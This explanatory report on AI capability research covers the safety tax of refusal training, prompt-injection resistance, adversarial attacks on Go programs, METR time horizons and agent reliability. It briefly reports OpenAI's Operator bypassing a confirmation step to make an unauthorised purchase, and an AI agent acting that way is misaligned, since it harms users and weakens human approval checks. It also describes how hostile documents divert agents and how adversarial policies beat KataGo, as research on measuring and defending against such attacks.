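Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. The model went through the 1,000 examples five times, and every example showed brief thinking and then a stop. The model may have learned to stop early on mathematics problems too. Training on SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning, lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, and nearly half of that drop came from three questions on a 30-question mathematics test.

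Results for the other two models suggest that the size of this loss does not depend only on how much safer a model becomes. SafeChain lowered LIMO's science score from 49.5% to 41.4%, yet the model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest that examples close to a model's own way of writing do less damage.

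To separate the effect of refusing from the effect of retraining, the researchers would have needed a copy trained on 1,000 harmless examples in the same style. A formal definition of the safety tax in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) leaves the same question open. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

whenever this is positive. By this definition, any lost reasoning counts as a cost of safety, even if the same amount of training on cookery recipes would have done as much harm.

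### Why the results differ

The results from OpenAI and from Huang and colleagues can both be right. OpenAI mixed attacks with ordinary tasks and rewarded the model for completing them, so a change that damaged useful skills would have earned less reward. Huang and colleagues' safety examples contained only harmful questions, and nothing in that stage of training penalised the model for forgetting mathematics.

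OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which did less damage than imitation in Huan and colleagues' experiment. But reinforcement learning can still weaken a model's other skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. According to the survey, known remedies reduce these losses, but a slight loss remains.

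The two experiments also taught different behaviour. An agent resisting a prompt injection has to ignore one instruction and carry on with its work, whereas a model trained only to refuse learns to stop. A loss in reasoning is also easier to find in Huang and colleagues' work, because they published reasoning scores from before and after safety training.

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning and others that take safety examples from an existing reasoning model. The method in *SAVeR²* starts with imitation, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can verify. If methods like these work, the trade-off between safety and reasoning comes from crude training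 rather than a basic conflict.

An older OpenAI paper, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to apply written safety rules. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then showed a model the relevant rules along with each request, collected answers whose chain of thought referred to those rules, and removed the rules from the requests. Imitating these examples taught the model the rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that could read the rules.

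The resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI, like Huang and colleagues, trained for reasoning first and safety second, so a model trained in that order can resist jailbreaks and still be useful. But o1 and GPT-4o differed in much more than safety training, and the published comparison doesn't show whether o1 would have reasoned better without that training.

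Deliberative alignment also helps explain the earlier experiments, in which longer reasoning mainly helped models apply rules they already had. In deliberative alignment, the developer supplied the rules through training and the model's reasoning ability made them more useful, so resistance to jailbreaks depended on both.

### Go programs under attack

Go is a useful test outside language because winning is easy to define and the attacker can make only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack that beat KataGo. The attacker lures the program into building a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can easily learn to prevent this.

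*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions that occur in the attack. The second was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

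All three defences failed against attackers that trained on the finished program. The table shows how often the attacker won when the program examined 4,096 or 65,536 positions before each move. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train the program.

| Defence | Attacker's wins, 4,096 positions | Attacker's wins, 65,536 positions | Attacker's training computation |
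|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | 10% |
| Practice from attack positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | – | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After practising from attack positions, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and after the nine rounds it beat nearly all the earlier attackers. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The transformer's attacker needed far more computation than the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained for a fairly short time.

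Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. People hardly notice the differences between them, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next. Training on attacks had taught it to recognise particular shapes, but not the general idea that such a ring can be captured.

The nine rounds also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original, undefended program beat the defended one in 66% of normal games. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem can't explain this decline, because perfect play in Go would also be safe against every attack. More likely causes are the training method and the 18% of games that KataGo played against a strange and generally weak opponent.

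A later network design improved both ordinary play and robustness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers to combine local detail with a view of the whole board. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on the same million human games. Against a set of KataGo models, the mixed network won 60.9% of its games and the convolutional network won 53.6%. In positions from 24 recorded games, the mixed network also cut the success rate of the known attack from 70.4% to 23.9%.

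This is some evidence of a shared cause, because a poor view of the whole board seems to have limited both skill and robustness. But Ju and colleagues tested only recorded attacks. Tseng and colleagues had found that any fixed attack was fairly easy to stop, but their defended programs lost to new attackers trained against them.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 have a similar gap. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do considerably better. However, OpenAI trained on a much wider variety of tasks and defenders than the Go researchers did, and Tseng and colleagues identified a lack of diversity as one of the two main weaknesses of existing defences.

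The table summarises the main training experiments. A dash means that the researchers reported no clear result of that kind.

| What the model trained on | Improved | Stayed about level | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, by reinforcement learning | Mathematics, science questions, programming | Following instructions | – |
| Mathematics, by imitating long solutions | Mathematics, science questions | – | Programming, following instructions |
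| Reasoning, by imitation (s1.1-32B) | Mathematics, science questions | – | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Refusals, by imitation (s1.1-32B) | Refusal of harmful requests | – | Mathematics, science questions |
| Attacks mixed with ordinary tasks (GPT-5.6) | Resistance to familiar and unfamiliar prompt injections | Ordinary capabilities, according to OpenAI | – |
| Written safety rules (o1, compared with GPT-4o) | Resistance to jailbreaks, willingness to answer harmless requests | – | – |
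| Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go | Resistance to earlier attacks, and partly to new ones | – | Ordinary play |

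## AI agents on long tasks

An agent that works for hours may have to reason, keep to a plan and read material from strangers in the same job. Tests on long tasks measure how quickly agents are improving at whole jobs, and results from inside AI companies show how much of that progress carries over to ordinary work. But the main tests don't include attackers, so the success rate in a job where the agent might be attacked has to be worked out separately.

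### From repeated runs to a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person when an agent succeeds at it half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems.

For each agent, METR finds the logistic curve that makes the recorded successes and failures most likely. A task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. METR then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs to see how much the answer varies. The curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

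horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The shape of the fitted curve can give a better agent a shorter 50% horizon. Recent models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR (2026) tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

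The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. For the rest, someone familiar with the task estimated the length, and METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true figure. The longest listed times are likely to be too long, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. This probably inflates the time horizons of the best models.

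Estimates of recent models' time horizons are therefore very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Excluding the few publicly available tasks lowers the estimate from 12 hours to about seven. By May 2026, METR was warning that this collection of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

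The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task length is overestimated by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same.

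An error that changes with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, METR's strongest testers may have attempted the hardest tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical tester, and horizons would be growing faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the earlier plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update showed some capabilities still growing exponentially.

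A doubling time of four months is faster than the long-run rate. Cotra, who works at METR, says horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate a horizon grows less than fourfold in a year, while doubling every four months makes it grow eightfold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models in March 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours roughly a year later. That is almost four doublings, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ranges from fewer than three to more than six.

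The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer than those in the original collection. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably, an evaluation can meet this bar without being useful to METR's staff.

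Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when a program can check an answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to judging whether an evaluation will be informative or whether a research direction is worth months of work. Agents are weaker where this kind of training is harder, as the separate-work hypothesis predicts. But agents still improved at evaluation design within a year, and the scores alone cannot show whether this came from general progress or was another case of developers training models for a specific skill. These tasks also differ from the original ones in more than length. Grading a philosophical argument takes judgement but not necessarily a long plan, so a low score may reflect a weakness in reasoning rather than in planning.

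### What a longer horizon means

METR's usual curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen tested this in October 2026, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced the assumption with

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where t is the task's length, α is the system's ability, and f is a curve that can bend but never falls. All the systems share the same f and β. The fitted f was close to a straight line except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier.

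Fithian and Nguyen also predicted results on families of tasks they had left out of the fitting, because a more flexible curve always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well as a less flexible one. Their method predicted these results more accurately than METR's on all 12 measures. The largest corrections were to estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Part of the rapid growth in estimated horizons while leading models were in that range therefore came from the flat stretch of the curve.

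Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's original plot, so the plot may track skill at software tasks well even where its units are misleading. However, nobody knows the shape of f for tasks of several days or weeks. Another flat stretch there would make horizons jump with little real progress, and a steep one would make them stall while agents were still improving.

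In the same data, agents' failures seem to depend on more than task length and chance. If each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

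If agents failed mainly through rare slips at random steps, as the compounding formula assumes, they should have mixed results on most tasks near their horizon. The pattern suggests that many failures happen because the agent can't do something specific to the task, or is much less accurate than usual at a few steps. If so, making it slightly more accurate at every step would help less than the formula implies. The missing ability could be reasoning, planning or knowledge of a particular tool, and a record of successes and failures does not show which.

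### Agents doing research at AI companies

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have a clear scope, need little outside knowledge and are scored automatically. METR rates each one on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. METR has found that agents do worse on the messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The human testers are also new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

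OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the real research tasks that employees give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

METR's curve allows a rough comparison between this growth and the benchmark trend. The odds of success rose from 0.30 (23 to 77) to 0.85 (46 to 54), a factor of about 2.9. If β is 1, the horizon grew by the same factor in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months, which is close to the rate on METR's tasks. The estimate depends on β and assumes that employees handed over equally difficult tasks in both months. They may have delegated harder work as the agents improved, or learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

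The agents did much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the process of running finished models. Monitoring may take a person many hours but require few decisions. If so, human time is a poor measure of how much planning a task requires, and a single time horizon for all research work would hide large differences between tasks.

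The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes the 46% figure as a sign that AI development may speed up. But The Rundown AI also reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they overstate the agents' performance if most of those tasks failed.

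### How large is the gap between benchmarks and work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend badly overstates what agents can do. Naam found that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam derived a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predict.

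The benchmark figures in this comparison are estimates that Naam made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. The September estimate is at the very edge of the range covered by METR's older task collection, which has no task longer than 30 hours. An error in the conversion could change the ratios considerably.

The gap also depends on the success rate required. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of somewhat over two hours, roughly 12 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon. The horizon's growth rate may also depend on the required success rate, because success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in the same year that Naam found slow growth in the 80% horizon.

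Critics have objected to Naam that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Suppose that 15% are, for example because an employee asks for an analysis of data that no longer exist. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. If β is 1 and h is the agent's 50% horizon on possible tasks, its 80% horizon over all tasks falls from a quarter of h to a sixteenth, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however good it was. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because people have completed most of them.

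Naam is probably right that internal work is harder for agents than the benchmark. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reported the same difference, and METR's own results on messy tasks support it. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the benchmark horizon could be three times or a hundred times too long for real work. Critics suggest that Anthropic, which publishes less internal data than OpenAI, may be well ahead of both companies in Naam's comparison.

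### Accuracy and reliability

An average success rate does not tell a user whether the next attempt will work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
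| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules such as protecting personal data, and how much harm results |

Researchers found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy improved more. The results were similar for all the leading developers.

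Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. If it succeeds in nine runs out of ten, p is 0.9 and the task scores 0.8², or 0.64. A task at which it always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one at which it succeeds half the time scores 0.

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency scores. Suppose one always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three, while another has a 70% chance of success at every task. Both are 70% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.16. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does. However, if a program can recognise a correct result, three attempts by the second agent will produce at least one 97% of the time.

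Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of raw capability, but this is only partly true of outcome consistency. The consistency score is an average of squares, which can't be smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with overall accuracy A must score at least (2A − 1)². At 95% accuracy the minimum is 0.81, while at 50% accuracy any score from 0 to 1 is possible. An agent that becomes almost perfectly accurate therefore has to become consistent as well. Consistency can lag only while the agent still makes a fair number of mistakes, as most agents do on difficult work.

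The robustness scores divide accuracy in changed conditions by accuracy in ordinary ones. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when its tools sometimes time out, it scores 0.9. The changes are accidental faults or harmless differences in wording and format, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks. An attacker, unlike a faulty tool, adapts to the agent's weaknesses, so an agent could get a perfect robustness score and still follow instructions hidden in an email.

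Slow progress in reliability is evidence against the simplest form of the shared-cause hypothesis, in which one underlying ability improves everything at the same rate. It doesn't rule out a shared ability that affects accuracy more than reliability. Developers may also have put little work into reliability, because the usual benchmarks measure average success.

### Adding hostile documents to a long task

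The following calculation shows why an exposed agent needs resistance to attack as well as accuracy. Suppose a task has n steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability p, and the agent reads m hostile documents, each of which diverts it with probability q. Then

probability of success = pⁿ · (1 − q)^m

This assumes that steps and attacks are independent, that the agent cannot repair a mistake, and that one successful attack ruins the task. The table's figures of 100 steps and two hostile documents are invented for illustration. The attack rates of 0.5% and 8.5% are the lowest and highest from the later Gray Swan competition.

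| Accuracy per step | No hostile documents | Two, each working 0.5% of the time | Two, each working 8.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 36% | 31% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 84% |

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent's own mistakes cause most of the failures, and a developer would gain little by making it more resistant to attack. At 99.9%, the two hostile documents reduce the more vulnerable agent's chance of success more than its own mistakes across all 100 steps do. Reducing its errors tenfold raises its success rate only from 76% to 83%, and even perfect accuracy would not get it above 84%. Each hostile document lowers this agent's chance of success about as much as 89 extra steps would, compared with five extra steps for the more resistant agent.

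Longer tasks usually involve more reading. If the agent meets one hostile document every 50 steps, vulnerability to attack limits how long a task it can complete, regardless of its accuracy:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time, no attacks | Same, attacks working 0.5% of the time | Same, attacks working 8.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 693 | 630 | 250 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 3,460 | 370 |

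At the higher attack rate, the agent cannot get beyond about 390 steps, however accurate it becomes. A time horizon that METR measures without attackers could therefore be many times longer than the agent's horizon in a job where strangers can write to it.

The formula holds whether or not the capabilities share a cause, but the two hypotheses predict different results when developers improve one capability. If each capability needs separate work, raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% leaves the attack rate at 8.5%, and the agent in the first table reaches 83%. If they share a cause, and the same improvement in reasoning also cut the attack rate tenfold, to 0.85%, the agent would reach 97%. For prompt injection, the experiments on longer reasoning suggest a result between these two.

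The result also depends on the attacks being independent. If both documents contain the same attack, and the agent either always falls for it or never does, the second document adds no risk and the success rate is 83% instead of 76%. The competition rates come from people trying hard to break the models, and most documents an agent reads at work contain no attack.

A success rate also counts every failure equally. A user can ask an agent to retry a failed program repair, but can't undo the leak of a password. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

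### Limiting what an agent may do

A company that can't make an agent resistant enough can restrict it instead. It can keep strangers' documents away from the agent, remove its ability to send messages, or require a person to approve certain actions. In the example, removing the hostile documents raises the more vulnerable agent's success rate from 76% to 90%, without any change to the model. However, the agent then can't do jobs that require reading what strangers have written, such as answering a company's email.

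When Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, in August 2025, it cited the risk of prompt injection, limited the first trial to 1,000 subscribers, and blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services. Those users could not give it banking tasks, even if it could have planned and carried them out well.

Requiring a person's approval reduces the risk but uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. This safeguard can also fail without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, another browser agent, bypassed the confirmation step and bought something its user had not authorised.

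## Expert judgement and forecasts about joint progress

The best-known survey result covers only whether researchers doubt that current AI methods are enough. Researchers who doubt this may not believe that reasoning, planning and resistance to attack need separate solutions. Forecasts of outcomes that require several advances depend heavily on whether those advances tend to arrive together.

### What AI researchers said in 2025

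In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field. For the report, it also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. TechSpot reported that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

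The 475 respondents chose whether to take part, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 4 percentage points, doesn't apply. They also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may also describe only part of the sample.

A respondent would have answered "unlikely" whether they expected one discovery to fix everything or expected ten unrelated problems. The wording also doesn't define a current approach, and the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were arriving. Respondents who took scaling to mean larger pre-training runs could say that later gains from reinforcement learning prove them right, while those who already counted reinforcement learning as a current approach have more reason to reconsider.

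The panel's list of AI's shortcomings, as The Decoder summarised it, included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past episodes and causal reasoning. The panel did not settle whether such problems share a solution. In the chapter on ethics and safety, it asks how many of that area's problems a single method could address and how many need their own. According to the report, most scientists are pessimistic about solving factuality and trustworthiness soon. The report counts robustness as part of trustworthiness, and the chapter on that subject covers robustness to small changes in training data. The chapter on reasoning mentions attackers only in connection with formal methods that check how well neural networks withstand them.

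Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques, which apply explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. That estimate now looks too high, because language models have since helped to prove famous conjectures, with symbolic software mainly checking the arguments.

Forecasts about agents have gone out of date even faster. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By 5 March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. An error like this about software tasks is weak evidence about how fast resistance to attack will improve.

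Other surveys ask AI company staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions. It had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar surveys.

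### Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made a forecast by listing everything that would have to go right. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They then estimated a probability for each of ten conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
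| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Companies greatly expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
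| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five conditions multiply to about 1.1% and those of the last five to about 38%, which gives 0.4% for all ten. None of the conditions is specifically about planning or resistance to attack. But a forecaster who expects useful agents to need a separate breakthrough in each of the three capabilities is making the same kind of argument.

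Critics objected that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not treated the steps as independent. They estimated each probability assuming that progress was otherwise on course, and their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower without that assumption.

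Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but estimating them is hard. A 30% chance that war derails progress may be reasonable while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan. But the estimate is supposed to assume that production has already expanded massively, which makes 30% less reasonable. One of the two forecasters accepted that the estimate might be too high for this reason.

### How correlation changes the result

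Suppose useful agents need one advance in reasoning, one in planning and one in resistance to attack, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date. The probability that all three arrive by then is 12.5% (0.5³) if the advances are independent, and 50% if they always come together.

For the cases in between, let a normally distributed variable represent progress on each capability, and let the advance arrive if that variable is above its mean. If every pair of variables has the same correlation ρ, then

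P(all three arrive) = 1/8 + 3·arcsin(ρ) / (4π)

When ρ is 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6 and the probability is 25%.

| Correlation between each pair | Chance that all three arrive |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (a mild trade-off) | 8% |
| 0 (independent) | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 35% |
| 1 (always together) | 50% |

A simpler way to derive the 25% from a correlation of 0.5 uses four independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, one for the progress made on each capability and one for a difficulty that all three face. An advance arrives if its progress exceeds the difficulty. The shared difficulty supplies half the variance of each difference between progress and difficulty, so the differences correlate at 0.5. All three advances arrive only if the difficulty is the lowest of the four numbers, which has a 25% chance because each number is equally likely to be the lowest.

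In the same example, the correct estimate for the reasoning advance is 1/2. Once it has arrived, the difficulty is probably low, so the chance of the planning advance rises to 2/3. If both have arrived, the chance of the third is 3/4. The chance of all three is therefore 25%. A forecaster who estimates 50% each time gets 12.5%, half the correct figure, and the error grows with the number of conditions. For ten advances, the true probability in this model is 1 in 11, about 9%, but ten estimates of 50% multiply to about 0.1%.

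A joint probability doesn't show how the capabilities are connected. If reasoning and planning always arrived together and resistance to attack were independent of both, the chance of all three would again be 25%.

A forecaster can't put the correlations between test scores directly into this formula, because they describe how existing models differ. The forecaster needs to know how uncertainty about one future advance relates to uncertainty about another. Changes in investment could link these uncertainties even in Burnham's "contingent" world, where each ability takes unrelated work. Developers could afford more work on all three abilities if investment in AI doubled, and less if it collapsed.

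### Getting round a missing advance

Multiplication also gives too low a figure if developers can do without one of the conditions. Suppose the three advances are independent, but there is a 40% chance that companies can restrict their agents tightly enough to make up for weak resistance to attack. The probability of useful agents is then

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 17.5%

instead of 12.5%, though only for jobs that an agent can still do under those restrictions.

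Cotra has suggested that AI agents could avoid part of the planning problem by dividing long projects among themselves. An hour of debugging is hard to share out because each action depends on the previous one, but most year-long projects divide into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and split a large project among the rest. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, and workers benefit from understanding the whole project. Agents would still need long-horizon planning, but perhaps for weeks of work instead of years.

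The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that automating research and development would radically shorten the path to AGI. Automation could also make advances arrive together, since the same AI systems could work on reasoning one week and on defences against attack the next.

### Bottlenecks in AI research at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to assess how much AI research and development had accelerated there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively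 attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

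Limited compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas already slow AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. If better software and extra training compute used to contribute equally, and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold speed-up, but METR's criticisms of the earlier staff survey are a reason to treat that figure with caution.

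The assessment is only indirect evidence about joint progress. The published measurement is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a faster rise in a single number does not show whether every ability sped up or only some. If the internal index resembles the public one, it also hardly covers resistance to attack. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If AI speeds up research mainly on such tasks, abilities that are harder to score could fall further behind even as the average rises faster.

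### Three views of uneven ability

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI capabilities to remain uneven. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) compares two robot skills. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor does not react to it. Learning to hammer a nail is harder, because if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Programming and mathematics resemble walking, since a computer can run a program or check a formal proof exactly as it would outside training. Most office work involves other people, who are almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore does not expect AI to cause massive disruption in most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

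This explanation favours separate work over a shared cause as the source of progress, because each ability improves where developers can build a realistic environment for practising it. Resistance to attack is hard to train because attackers are people who adapt. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an AI attacker, and a program can often check whether an agent carried out a forbidden action. Models may therefore be easier to train against prompt injection than against requests whose harmfulness depends on judgement.

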